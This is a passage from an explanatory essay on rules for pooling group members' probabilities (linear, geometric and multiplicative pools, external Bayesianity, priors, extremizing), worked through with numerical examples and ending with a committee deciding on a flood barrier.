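Averaging also leaves out people's reasons for their views. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97 percent sure of the right dose of a drug and an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent sure of the same dose. With equal weights, the average is 96.5 percent, so the colleague's agreement slightly lowers the doctor's confidence. Christensen thinks the agreement should raise it. That is especially plausible if the two doctors relied on different evidence, since each then has reasons the other lacks. If both were reading the same test result, 96.5 percent would be a sensible summary. A linear pool gives the same answer in both cases, and no choice of weights can take it above 97 percent.

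Preserving unanimity can be a mistake when members have private evidence. If both doctors were 97 percent sure on separate grounds, every linear pool would give exactly 97 percent, even if their combined evidence made the case much stronger. Dietrich and List conclude that fairness can justify linear pooling but accuracy cannot, even if more competent members get more weight. Averaging can also create correlations between events that every member considers independent. The result generally depends on whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling, but Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) show in *Consensus in Motion* that the order makes no difference when everyone already agreed on how likely that evidence was.

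## Combining probabilities by multiplication

A group that averages its members' credences can reach different conclusions depending on whether it averages them before or after the members learn new evidence. Suppose two engineers, Ines and Karl, are investigating why a pump failed, and there are three possible causes.

| | Worn bearing | Faulty wiring | Blocked inlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
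| Karl | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An inspection then shows that the inlet was clear. If the engineers averaged their credences with equal weights before the inspection, their averages were 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, and ruling out the inlet raises the probability of a worn bearing to 0.4/0.65 = 0.615. If they instead update on the inspection before averaging, Ines moves to 0.75 for the bearing and Karl to 0.4, and the average is 0.575.

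This gives power to whoever controls the evidence. Suppose the company will replace the bearings in all its pumps if the probability is above 0.6. A manager who wants new bearings can hold back the inspection report until the engineers have pooled their credences, and a manager who wants to save money can circulate it before they do. Dietrich and List point out that such a person might only be trying to improve the group's opinion, but someone would still have to decide which of the two figures was better.

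In 1964 Albert Madansky proposed a requirement that prevents this, called external Bayesianity. Pooling and then updating on public evidence must give the same result as updating and then pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew present his theorem that a linear pool is guaranteed to meet this requirement only if one person has all the weight. Other linear pools meet it only in special cases, such as when everyone agrees on what would follow from the evidence.

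### The geometric pool

The geometric pool does meet the requirement. For each possible world s, it raises each person's credence to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they sum to one:

P(s) = c · p₁(s)^w₁ · p₂(s)^w₂ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and c is the rescaling factor. With two people and equal weights, we take the square root of the product of their probabilities. For Ines and Karl the square roots are 0.346, 0.245 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.382, 0.270 and 0.348. Ruling out the inlet then gives the bearing a probability of 0.382/0.652 = 0.586. If the engineers update first, the square roots are √(0.75 × 0.4) = 0.548 and √(0.25 × 0.6) = 0.387, and the bearing again gets 0.586.

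The general proof is short. Let L(s) be the probability of the evidence in world s. To update, a person multiplies their credence in each world by L(s) and rescales. If everyone does this before pooling, the result is proportional to

[p₁(s)L(s)]^w₁ · … · [pₙ(s)L(s)]^wₙ = p₁(s)^w₁ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ · L(s)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights sum to one, so the last factor equals L(s). A group that pooled first and then updated would also multiply by L(s).

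We need less decisive evidence than in the pump example to see why the weights must sum to one. Ruling out a world multiplies credences by 0 or 1, and neither number changes when raised to a positive power. Suppose the engineers find a maintenance log that is twice as likely to exist if the bearing was worn as if the wiring was faulty. Ines's odds on the bearing, meaning the probability that it was to blame divided by the probability that it was not, rise from 3 to 6, and Karl's rise from 2/3 to 4/3. The geometric pool of the new odds is √8 ≈ 2.83, and pooling before updating gives the same result, 2 × √2. If the engineers multiplied their odds instead, they would get 4 by pooling first and 8 by updating first, because updating first counts the log twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) makes the same point about plain products.

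For a yes-or-no question, the geometric pool averages the logarithms of people's odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats log-odds as a measure of the strength of evidence. On this reading, if people start from a common prior, the pool is the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is of average strength for the group. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the geometric pool as the set of probabilities closest on average to the members' own, as measured by relative entropy. But relative entropy depends on the direction of measurement, and the linear pool is closest in the other direction, so this is a weak argument against linear pooling. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) gives a better one. A thorough Bayesian would treat other people's opinions as evidence and update on them. Under certain assumptions, a geometric pool matches the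 result of this updating, while a linear pool can do so only in trivial cases.

### Other rules that meet the requirement

Rules other than the geometric pool also satisfy external Bayesianity and respect unanimity, because the weights could depend on how much people disagree. Shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it never changes the ratio between one person's odds and another's. A group could therefore use equal weights when two members' odds differ by less than a factor of ten, and otherwise adopt the chair's odds, and it would get the same result whether it pooled or updated first.

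A group can exclude such rules by adding a condition that *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes. Before rescaling, the group's figure for a world must depend only on which world it is and on the members' credences in it. Only geometric pools satisfy this condition together with external Bayesianity, unanimity and a ban on negative weights. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions in such theorems technical and not compelling in themselves. The case for the geometric pool is therefore less complete than the case for averaging, which needs only two simple requirements.

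People can also manipulate externally Bayesian rules in other ways. Suppose two people use an equal-weight geometric pool for a yes-or-no question, and one has a credence of 0.8 while the other reports 0.5. If the first person honestly reports 0.8, the pooled probability is 0.67, but if they exaggerate and report 16/17, or about 0.941, it is exactly 0.8. Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, proves that when there are three or more outcomes, no externally Bayesian rule that treats members alike and responds continuously to their reports can fully prevent this. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes bring the group closer to their own view by misreporting it. Feys measures closeness by ratios of probabilities.

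### Whether evidence should change people's weights

Some theorists think external Bayesianity is the wrong requirement. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, describes two experts on a disease. Alice gives probabilities of 0.9 to no outbreak, 0.1 to a mild one and 0 to a severe one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions would presumably give mild and severe a probability of 0.5 each. But someone who had heard the original forecasts would have reason to trust Alice less, because she had thought an outbreak unlikely. Averaging the original forecasts and then updating gives a mild outbreak a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

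Elkin and Pettigrew raise the same objection and cite a theorem of Raiffa's about such cases. Updating a linear pool on new evidence produces a linear pool of the members' updated credences, but with new weights. Each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the credence they gave to the evidence. Ines had given a clear inlet a probability of 0.8 and Karl had given it 0.5, so their equal weights become 8/13 and 5/13, and the updated pool's probability is 8/13 × 0.75 + 5/13 × 0.4 = 0.615. Bayes' theorem gives the same weights for a group that believes one of its members has the right probabilities but does not know which.

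So a group that keeps a record of its members' forecasts can go on averaging if it adjusts the weights whenever evidence arrives, and the manager's timing then makes no difference. A group that hears only current opinions cannot make this adjustment. Yang weakens external Bayesianity to require only that the order of pooling and updating not matter when the experts already agreed on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. With his other assumptions, including a version of the Pareto principle, this weaker requirement leads to linear pooling, whereas full external Bayesianity leads to a dictatorship.

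### Zero probabilities

A geometric pool cannot combine Alice's and Bob's original forecasts. For each possibility, either Alice or Bob has a credence of zero, so every product is zero, and no rescaling can make the results sum to one. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for people who give every possible world a positive probability.

When only some worlds are given a probability of zero by someone, the pool is still defined, but anyone with positive weight can veto a world by giving it zero. If one member of a committee of twenty does this, the committee's probability for that world is also zero, even if the other nineteen are nearly certain of it. Later evidence cannot undo this, because updating only multiplies the zero by another number.

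Credences close to zero have a milder version of the same effect. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster who says 0.001 and another who says 0.5. With equal weights, their geometric pool is about 0.03, while their average is about 0.25. If the first forecaster instead says one in a million, the geometric pool falls to about 0.001, but the average hardly changes. Giving the low number this much influence is reasonable if the confident forecaster has strong evidence, but dangerous if they are careless with small numbers. A group could set a minimum credence for every world, but the pooled probability of an unlikely event would then depend heavily on the minimum it chose.

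### Private evidence

The case for the geometric pool assumes that members have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. If Ines and Karl study the same oil sample and both conclude that there is a 0.9 probability that the bearing was worn, the group has no reason to adopt any other figure.

Now suppose that Ines tests the oil while Karl analyses a recording of the pump, and neither sees the other's results. Both start with a credence of 0.5 that the bearing was worn, and both finish at 0.9. Each result must therefore have been nine times as likely with a worn bearing as with a sound one. If the two results are independent given the condition of the bearing, together they are 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely with a worn bearing, and the probability that it was worn is 81/82 = 0.988. Linear and geometric pools both give 0.9, the same probability as after one test.

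Dietrich and List propose a different requirement for private evidence, called individualwise Bayesianity. It should make no difference whether one member learns something before the group pools its credences or the whole group learns it afterwards. The only rules that satisfy this, when everyone gives every world a positive probability, are multiplicative pools:

P(s) = c · P₀(s) · p₁(s) · p₂(s) · … · pₙ(s)

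Here P₀ is a fixed set of probabilities that the group uses for calibration, and c again makes the results sum to one.

To see why no other rule works, suppose that Ines and Karl start out considering all worlds equally likely, and call the group's probabilities at that point P₀. Ines then receives evidence whose likelihood in each world s is proportional to p₁(s), which changes her credences to p₁. Under the requirement, the group must update as if it had received her evidence itself, so its probabilities become proportional to P₀(s) · p₁(s). Karl's evidence likewise multiplies them by p₂(s), making them proportional to P₀(s) · p₁(s) · p₂(s). Any positive credences could have come from equal ones in this way, so the formula must hold for all of them.

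### Removing the shared prior

The right choice of P₀ depends on what people believed before they received their private evidence. Suppose they all started with the same prior credences, p. If nobody has learned anything since, everyone reports p and the group should adopt p too. This fixes P₀ as proportional to 1/p(s)^(n − 1). Each of the n reports contains the prior, so the group has to remove n − 1 copies of it. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the formula for two people and a yes-or-no question, where π is the prior probability:

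combined odds = o₁ · o₂ · (1 − π)/π

Suppose two doctors know that 10 percent of patients like theirs have a certain disease. Each runs a different test and ends up with a credence of 0.5 that the patient has it. Each test has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1, so both doctors have found evidence for the disease. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds of 1/9 gives combined odds of 1 × 1 × 9 = 9, or a probability of 0.9. Without the correction for the prior, the combined odds would be 1 and the probability 0.5.

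Identical reports can therefore call for very different conclusions. The table shows the result when two people with independent evidence both report 0.9.

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.450 |

In the last row, both people have found evidence against the claim. Neither piece of evidence alone would make the person who found it seriously doubt the claim, but together they make it more likely false than true. A group that had to preserve unanimity would answer 0.9 in every row, which is right only when the prior was 0.9 and neither person's evidence changed it. Christensen's two doctors, who were 97 and 96 percent sure of a drug dose, would reach 99.9 percent if they had started from a 50 percent prior and relied on independent evidence.

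If P₀ is chosen correctly, the group also gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating on public evidence. Suppose the engineers, each at 0.9 from an even prior, both read a log that doubles everyone's odds. If they pool first, their pooled odds of 81 double to 162. If they update first, each has odds of 18, and the product is 324. The log is now shared information, so the prior odds have also doubled, from 1 to 2, and dividing by 2 gives 162 again. The multiplicative pool violates external Bayesianity only if the group keeps P₀ fixed after everyone's background information has changed.

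All this requires the group to know the prior. When members started from different priors, Dietrich and List suggest dividing each member's probabilities by that member's prior, then multiplying the results together and by a single prior for the group. They would form the group's prior with a geometric pool, because differences between priors reflect different readings of shared information. They admit that this demands a lot of information, and few committees could say what each member thought before seeing any private evidence.

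### When evidence overlaps

Tammet and colleagues list three conditions for multiplying probabilities. The reports must be calibrated, so that claims given a probability of 0.8 turn out true 80 percent of the time. The people reporting must start from the same prior. Their evidence must also be independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. If two people are repeating the same evidence, the geometric pool is exactly right, and multiplication counts it twice.

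In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg use a coin of unknown bias to show a case where multiplication works. Two people begin with all biases equally likely, and each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Multiplying their probabilities for each possible bias gives exactly what someone would believe after seeing all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads. The geometric pool also centres on a fair coin but is more spread out, matching what someone would believe after seeing 10 heads in 20 tosses. The linear pool has two humps, one near each person's result, and gives little probability to a fair coin, even though the combined data support that bias best.

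Members of real groups often share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose three experts each report 0.9 from an even prior, but two of them have read the same laboratory result. Multiplying all three reports gives 0.9986, and the geometric pool gives 0.9. The right answer is 0.988, which the group gets by counting the two overlapping reports as one and then multiplying. Dietrich and List note that evidence shared by only some members requires a more complicated rule of this sort, and that correlated evidence undermines individualwise Bayesianity altogether. Forecasters who cannot trace the overlap sometimes average the log-odds and then push the result away from 0.5, which is called extremizing.

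### Trusting two experts

Pettigrew and Weisberg also describe a problem for anyone who trusts two experts and plans to adopt a probability between theirs. Trusting an expert here means adopting that expert's probability after learning only that probability. They cite a proof by Zhang that, with finitely many possibilities, such a person must be certain that the experts will never disagree.

To see why, suppose the highest figure either expert might give is 0.9, and the person learns that one expert has said 0.9. Trusting that expert means adopting 0.9. But the other expert might say something lower and can't say anything higher, so the planned compromise would sometimes be below 0.9 and never above it. Its expected value would then be less than 0.9, which contradicts trusting the first expert. To avoid this contradiction, the other expert must also say 0.9 whenever the first does, and the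 same argument then applies to the next highest figure. Multiplication avoids the problem because its results can lie outside the range of the two reports.

### The order in which someone consults peers

Another argument for multiplication concerns someone who reads other people's opinions one at a time. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, call the plain product, with no correction for the prior, "upco", short for "updating on the credences of others".

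Suppose two candidates, Xu and Young, are running for different seats. A voter gives Xu a 0.4 chance of winning and Young a 0.5 chance, and thinks the two results are correlated.

| | Both win | Only Xu wins | Only Young wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After both columns, using upco | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

One newspaper column gives Xu a 0.8 chance of winning, and another gives Young 0.6. After reading each column, the voter pools the columnist's probability with their own and adjusts their other credences by Jeffrey conditionalization. After the column on Xu, for example, the voter keeps the same credences about Young given that Xu wins and given that Xu loses, but reweights them to fit the new probability that Xu wins. The order in which the voter reads the columns should not affect their final credences.

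With averaging, the order in which the voter reads the columns affects the result. Young's chance ends up at 0.592 if the voter reads about Xu first and 0.627 if the voter reads about Young first. With upco, it is 0.724 either way, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The voter's credences begin in the proportions 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. Reading the column about Xu multiplies these by 8, 8, 2 and 2, and reading the column about Young multiplies them by 6, 4, 6 and 4. The resulting proportions simplify to 18 : 4 : 3 : 4.

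Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that guarantees this and also meets four other conditions. Swapping the two people's credences must not change the result. Small changes in credence must not make the result jump. If one person's credence is 0.5, the result must rise with the other's. Two credences of 0.5 must combine to 0.5. The geometric pool meets all four conditions, but its results depend on the order of reading.

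Pettigrew and Weisberg do not claim that the conditions always hold. They consider equal treatment of the two opinions perhaps the most restrictive condition, because people often think one source is better informed than another. Order can also matter for good reason, as when a pundit gives wild answers because the interviewer talked to a rival first. Pettigrew and Weisberg expect few exceptions to the rule that two credences of 0.5 combine to 0.5, but the case of the two doctors, whose credences of 0.5 should combine to 0.9, is an exception. The doctors have to divide out the prior, as Pettigrew and Weisberg do with the coin. The guarantee about order also doesn't prevent double counting. If a voter reads the same forecast in two newspapers, Upco counts it twice, whichever paper the voter reads first.

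## Choosing and testing a rule for combining probabilities

Linear, geometric and multiplicative pools each meet a requirement that the other two generally break, so a group needs another test to choose between them. One possible test is whether a pool preserves independence. If every member thinks two events are independent, they should presumably be independent under the group's probabilities too.

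Suppose Nora and Otto manage a building with a pump in its basement, and want to know whether it will rain heavily this weekend and whether the pump will fail. Nora gives each event a probability of 0.9, and Otto gives each 0.1. Both think the events are independent, so each multiplies their own two credences to get the probability that both events will happen.

| | Rain and failure | Rain only | Failure only | Neither |
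|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Otto | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Linear pool | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Geometric pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.5. Independence would then require 0.25 for both together, but the pool gives 0.41. If two people have weights w and 1 − w, the excess is always

w(1 − w) · [p₁(X) − p₂(X)] · [p₁(Y) − p₂(Y)]

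which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of at least one of the events, a result that Elkin and Pettigrew trace to Robert Laddaga, who raised the problem in 1977. Smaller disagreements do less damage. In an example from Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, one person gives both events 0.5 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Averaging yields 0.365 for the pair, and independence would require 0.3575.

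The geometric pool passes this test. With four worlds, the events are independent exactly when the first and last probabilities in a row have the same product as the middle two. If that equation holds for each person, it still holds after the group raises the probabilities to powers, multiplies them across people and rescales.

The argument fails when the worlds are divided more finely. Suppose Nora and Otto now agree that rain and pump failure each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, so each of the four combinations gets 0.25. They disagree only about whether the basement will flood if both happen. Nora splits that 0.25 into 0.24 for a flood and 0.01 for a dry basement, and Otto does the reverse. The geometric mean is √(0.24 × 0.01) = 0.049 for each of these two worlds and 0.25 for each of the other three. After rescaling, their disagreement about flooding has lowered the probabilities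 of rain and pump failure to 0.41 each. The probability of both is 0.116, although independence would require 0.168. The linear pool keeps the agreed probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 in this case.

According to Pennock and Wellman, when two independent events both influence a third, the geometric pool usually makes the first two dependent, even if everyone agrees on which events influence which.

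### The impossibility results

Carl Wagner showed in 1984 that event-by-event rules cannot preserve independence, apart from degenerate ones such as dictatorships. Lehrer and Wagner give a version with exact conditions, which assumes that there are at least three possible worlds, that the group's probability for each world depends only on the members' credences in that world, and that a world to which everyone gives zero gets zero. Under these conditions, the only rule that preserves every shared judgment of independence is to copy one member's probabilities.

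The formula for the excess almost proves this. The conditions already force the group to use a linear pool. If one member with weight w reports Nora's original credences and everyone else reports Otto's, the excess is 0.64 × w(1 − w). This is zero only if w is 0 or 1, so any member with positive weight must have all the weight. The argument needs four worlds, and Lehrer and Wagner use a separate example for three.

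In 1987 Christian Genest and Wagner extended the result to rules that rescale. Their condition, as Pennock and Wellman state it, is that the group's probability for a world is proportional to some function of the members' credences in that world. With five or more worlds, copying one member is again the only rule that preserves all independence. Dietrich and List point out that this rules out every linear, geometric and multiplicative pool except dictatorships. The flooded basement example has five worlds, the smallest number at which a geometric pool can fail to preserve independence.

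### Which independence is worth keeping

Most of the independence covered by these theorems is not worth preserving. In Lehrer and Wagner's example, someone gives horse A a 1/9 chance of winning a race, B 2/9, C 4/9 and the rest of the field 2/9. "A or B wins" then has a probability of 1/3, and "B or C wins" has a probability of 2/3. Both are true only if B wins, which has a probability of 2/9, the product of 1/3 and 2/3. The two events are therefore independent, but only because the numbers happen to multiply that way. Dietrich and List therefore think a group should preserve only independence that reflects how events cause one another. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, similarly proposes methods for preserving common kinds of "epistemically significant" independence. These methods start from the group's actual opinions instead of seeking one formula for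 all possible opinions.

This answers the theorems but does not defend the geometric pool, because rain and pump failure are causally unrelated. Nora and Otto could instead pool each part of their model separately. They agree on 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for pump failure, and averaging their conditional credences in a flood, 0.96 and 0.04, gives 0.5. The two causes stay independent, and the probability of a flood is 0.125. But Pennock and Wellman prove that a rule of this kind essentially cannot depend on the members' credences alone. The result also depends on which events the group lists as causes of which, so the method suits groups that already agree on that.

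Elkin and Pettigrew offer a practical argument for preserving independence, taken from Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli. They argue that a group that doesn't preserve it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if both events occur. Nora and Otto value it at 0.41 euros, their average, but also at 0.25 euros, because they agree that the events are independent and have settled on 0.5 for each. Someone can sell them the ticket at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. If they use 0.41 throughout, they avoid this loss, because a linear pool is a coherent set of probabilities. The argument therefore applies only to a group that insists on both the averages and the independence.

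The correlation in the linear pool can even be correct. Suppose the group believes that either Nora or Otto has the right probabilities but has no idea which. Nora considers heavy rain nine times as likely as Otto does, so if it falls, the group should become 90 percent confident that Nora is right. Its probability that the pump will fail should then rise from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Rain doesn't affect the pump, but it is evidence about whose forecasts to trust. This reasoning fails if Nora and Otto have read different instruments and both readings are informative.

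### Matching the rule to the situation

A group first has to settle whether its members' probabilities describe alternative situations or are testimony about the same one. Tammet and colleagues illustrate alternatives with a question about "Cambridge". The answer is yes with probability 0.3 if the question is about the English city and 0.8 if it is about the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 0.55, which is the linear pool of the two numbers. The right weights are the probabilities of the readings, so if the question is about the English city with probability 0.7, the probability of yes is 0.45.

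Committee members are usually like witnesses to the same event, so their probabilities should be combined with the geometric pool if they share evidence and the multiplicative pool if their evidence is independent.

| What lies behind reports of 0.3 and 0.8 | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely alternatives | Linear pool | 0.55 |
| The same evidence, interpreted differently | Geometric pool | 0.57 |
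| Independent evidence, shared prior of 0.5 | Multiplicative pool | 0.63 |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 0.3 | Multiplicative pool | 0.80 |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 0.8 | Multiplicative pool | 0.30 |

The prior matters far more here than the choice between the three pools. If the prior was 0.3, the person who reports 0.3 has learned nothing, and the group should adopt the other person's 0.8. If the prior was 0.8, the group should adopt 0.3 for the same reason. Asking a committee's members what they thought beforehand is therefore probably more useful than debating whether to average or multiply their probabilities.

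Private evidence can also become shared during a meeting. Suppose two inspectors with independent evidence each raise their probability that a bridge is unsafe from 0.5 to 0.8. If they report before talking, the group should multiply their odds of 4 to get odds of 16, or a probability of 0.94. If they first tell each other everything, each should already be at 0.94, and multiplying their odds again would give 0.996. A group has to know whether its estimates were made before or after the discussion, so that it can multiply the odds in the first case and use the geometric pool in the second.

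The pools combine opinions about one event, so none of them applies when the numbers are probabilities of different events. For example, two computer programs might have chances of 0.3 and 0.8 of passing a test, and the group might want the chance that at least one will pass. That chance is 0.86 if their failures are independent, and 0.8 if the better program passes whenever the worse one does.

### The cost of the wrong rule

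Tammet and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by simulating situations in which they knew the right answer, with 100,000 rounds in each. They scored each rule by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The score can be interpreted as the growth in a gambler's money when the gambler bets all of it each round at even odds, split between yes and no in proportion to the pooled probability. A score of one bit means that the money doubles. The table shows how many bits per round a gambler using each rule loses compared with one who knows the true probability.

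| Situation | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternatives | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both people overconfident | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

These losses compound, so with independent evidence, a gambler who averages has about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as one who multiplies. When the reports describe alternatives, a gambler who multiplies loses money over time and would do better to always answer 0.5, which would at least preserve it. The plain product, which doesn't correct for the prior, also loses 0.056 bits per round when the prior is 0.3.

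In the third situation, each person reports the square of the odds that their evidence supports, for example 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The geometric pool of two such reports is √(16 × 16) = 16, which equals the correct product of 4 × 4. So the geometric pool can be exactly right for people with independent evidence if they are overconfident by the right amount.

The geometric pool's worst result in the table is 0.070, compared with 0.089 for the linear pool and 0.118 for the multiplicative pool. The geometric pool is therefore a reasonable default for a group that can't tell which situation it is in, though testing a different set of situations could easily change the ranking.

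A group that only counts how often it was right may never notice that it has the wrong rule. For two reports, the linear pool, the geometric pool and the plain product all exceed 0.5 in the same cases, when the reports add up to more than 1. They differ at other thresholds. In one test with independent evidence, someone had to decide whether to pay for a review that cost a fifth of the damage from an undetected fault. Using a mismatched pool raised the avoidable expense per round from 0.165 to 0.182 of that damage, an increase of about 10 percent.

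### Extremizing

Extremizing is the compromise for groups that cannot trace how their evidence overlaps. It needs only one number, γ, the power to which the group raises the odds from the geometric pool. A γ of 1 leaves the geometric pool unchanged. For n people with an even prior, a γ of n gives the multiplicative pool. If the geometric pool gives a probability of 0.7, a γ of 1.5 raises it to 0.78 and a γ of 2 raises it to 0.84.

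In 2014, studies by Jonathan Baron and colleagues and by Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a γ above 1 improved scores in forecasting tournaments. There is a theoretical reason to expect a similar result for averages. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that the average of different forecasts is miscalibrated even if each forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose n calibrated forecasters have forecasts with the same variance v, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The covariance between a calibrated forecast and the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so the average also has a covariance of v with the outcome. But the variance of the average is only v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The best straight-line correction therefore multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by

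n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For ten forecasters, this is 1.22 if ρ is 0.8 and 1.82 if ρ is 0.5. If they all give the same probability every time, it is 1 and the group should use the average unchanged.

This correction pushes forecasts away from the base rate, whereas the usual formula pushes them away from 0.5, which can be the opposite direction. Suppose ten forecasters average 0.2 for an event with a base rate of 0.1, and ρ is 0.5. The correction raises the forecast to about 0.28, but the usual formula with a γ of 1.5 lowers it to 0.11. For rare events, extremizing in the usual way may therefore discard evidence that the forecasters have found.

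In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, the best γ depended on how much people's evidence overlapped and how confident they were. For two calibrated people, it was 2 when their evidence was independent, 1 when it was identical, and 1.2 when each had one private observation and one that they shared. In the shared case, even the best γ lost 0.044 bits per round, because the right adjustment depended on what the two had observed in that round. For two underconfident people with independent evidence, who reported only the square root of the odds they should have, the best γ was 4. A group should therefore test a γ that worked in someone else's tournament before using it.

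### Weighting people by their record

Extremizing treats all members alike, but some are better forecasters than others. The best-known method for weighting members by skill comes from Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The analyst asks experts questions to which the analyst already knows the answers, then gives more weight to the experts whose answers are better calibrated and more informative.

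Using a different power for each person can produce a large gain. Tammet and colleagues simulated a pair in which one person squared the odds and the other took the square root. Raising the first person's odds to the power ½ and the second's to the power 2 before multiplying them earned 0.380 bits per round. The best result with the same power for both was 0.280.

The simulation assumed that the group knew exactly how each person distorted the odds, but real groups have to estimate this from past answers. Suppose one forecaster gets 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 70 percent, which is a big difference in skill. On a test of 20 unrelated questions, the worse forecaster will do at least as well as the better one nearly 30 percent of the time. With a record that short, a group should keep its weights close to equal.

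### Tests on real predictions

Machine learning researchers face the same choice when they combine several neural networks, and they can test rules on thousands of questions with known answers. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of averages with a parameter r, where r = 0 gives the geometric pool and r = 1 gives the linear pool. The paper proves that for any r from 0 to 1, the pool's logarithmic score on every question is at least as good as the average of its members' scores.

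This is easy to see for the geometric pool. Before rescaling, the logarithm of the pooled probability is the average of the members' logarithms. The geometric means add up to at most one, so rescaling never lowers them. Multiplication doesn't offer the same guarantee. If two people each give 0.1 to something that then happens, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives it only 0.012, which scores far worse than either person's forecast. Extremizing carries the same risk, so a group that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to use one of the two averages.

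Razafindralambo and colleagues combined ten networks at a time. The best r was between 0.3 and 0.5 for classifying skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for judging whether film reviews were positive, and between 1.2 and 1.6 for recognising 100 kinds of object in small photographs. Neither the linear nor the geometric pool was best on all three tasks. The networks in each group had the same design and learned from the same data, so they resemble committee members who have all read the same file. We can learn little from these results about people with private evidence.

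A group with enough past forecasts can run its own version of this test. It should score the candidate rules with a proper scoring rule, choose γ or the weights using some of the questions, and check the choice on the others, because a combining rule usually scores better on the questions used to tune it.

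## Combining probabilities and utilities separately, step by step

Once a group has chosen a rule for pooling credences, it can apply the two-stage method to a decision. Anna and Ben are a committee in another riverside town, deciding whether to build a flood barrier. The barrier would keep the town safe but close off the riverfront. Without it, the riverfront would stay open unless the river floods in the next twenty years.

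| | Open riverfront | Protected town, no riverfront | Flooded town | Credence in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.6 |

Anna wants the barrier. She thinks a flood is unlikely, but she would hardly miss the riverfront, so building is worth 0.98 to her and not building is worth 0.90. Ben opposes the barrier. He expects a flood but would rather risk one than lose the riverfront, so building is worth 0.38 to him and not building is worth 0.40.

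### The procedure

The committee first puts everyone's utilities on a common scale. Here each person's best outcome has a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, which assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to both people. The committee then chooses weights and adds the weighted utilities. With equal weights, the group's utility is 1 for the open riverfront, 0 for a flooded town and (0.98 + 0.38)/2 = 0.68 for a protected town.

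Next, the committee pools the credences and calculates the expected utility of each act. Building has a utility of 0.68 whether or not the river rises, so its expected utility is 0.68. The expected utility of not building equals the pooled probability of no flood. Linear pooling gives (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, which is less than 0.68, so the committee should build. Geometric pooling gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.600 for no flood and √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.245 for a flood, which rescale to 0.71 and 0.29. Since 0.71 is more than 0.68, the committee should then leave the riverfront open.

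The last step is to check how much the answer depends on these choices. Anna and Ben should build if the pooled probability of a flood is above 0.32, but the reasonable pooling methods give values both above and below that threshold.

| Pooling rule | Probability of a flood | Score for not building | Score for building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Geometric | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
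| Multiplicative, shared prior of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Multiplicative, shared prior of 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

If Anna and Ben have both read the same engineer's report and nothing else, the geometric pool is the right one and they should not build. If they have independent evidence, they need to know what each of them thought before seeing it.

The result also depends on the utility weights. If Anna's utilities have a weight of w and Ben's 1 − w, building scores 0.38 + 0.6w. Both pools favour building if w is above about 0.55, and neither does if w is below 0.45. Between those values, the result depends on the choice of pool.

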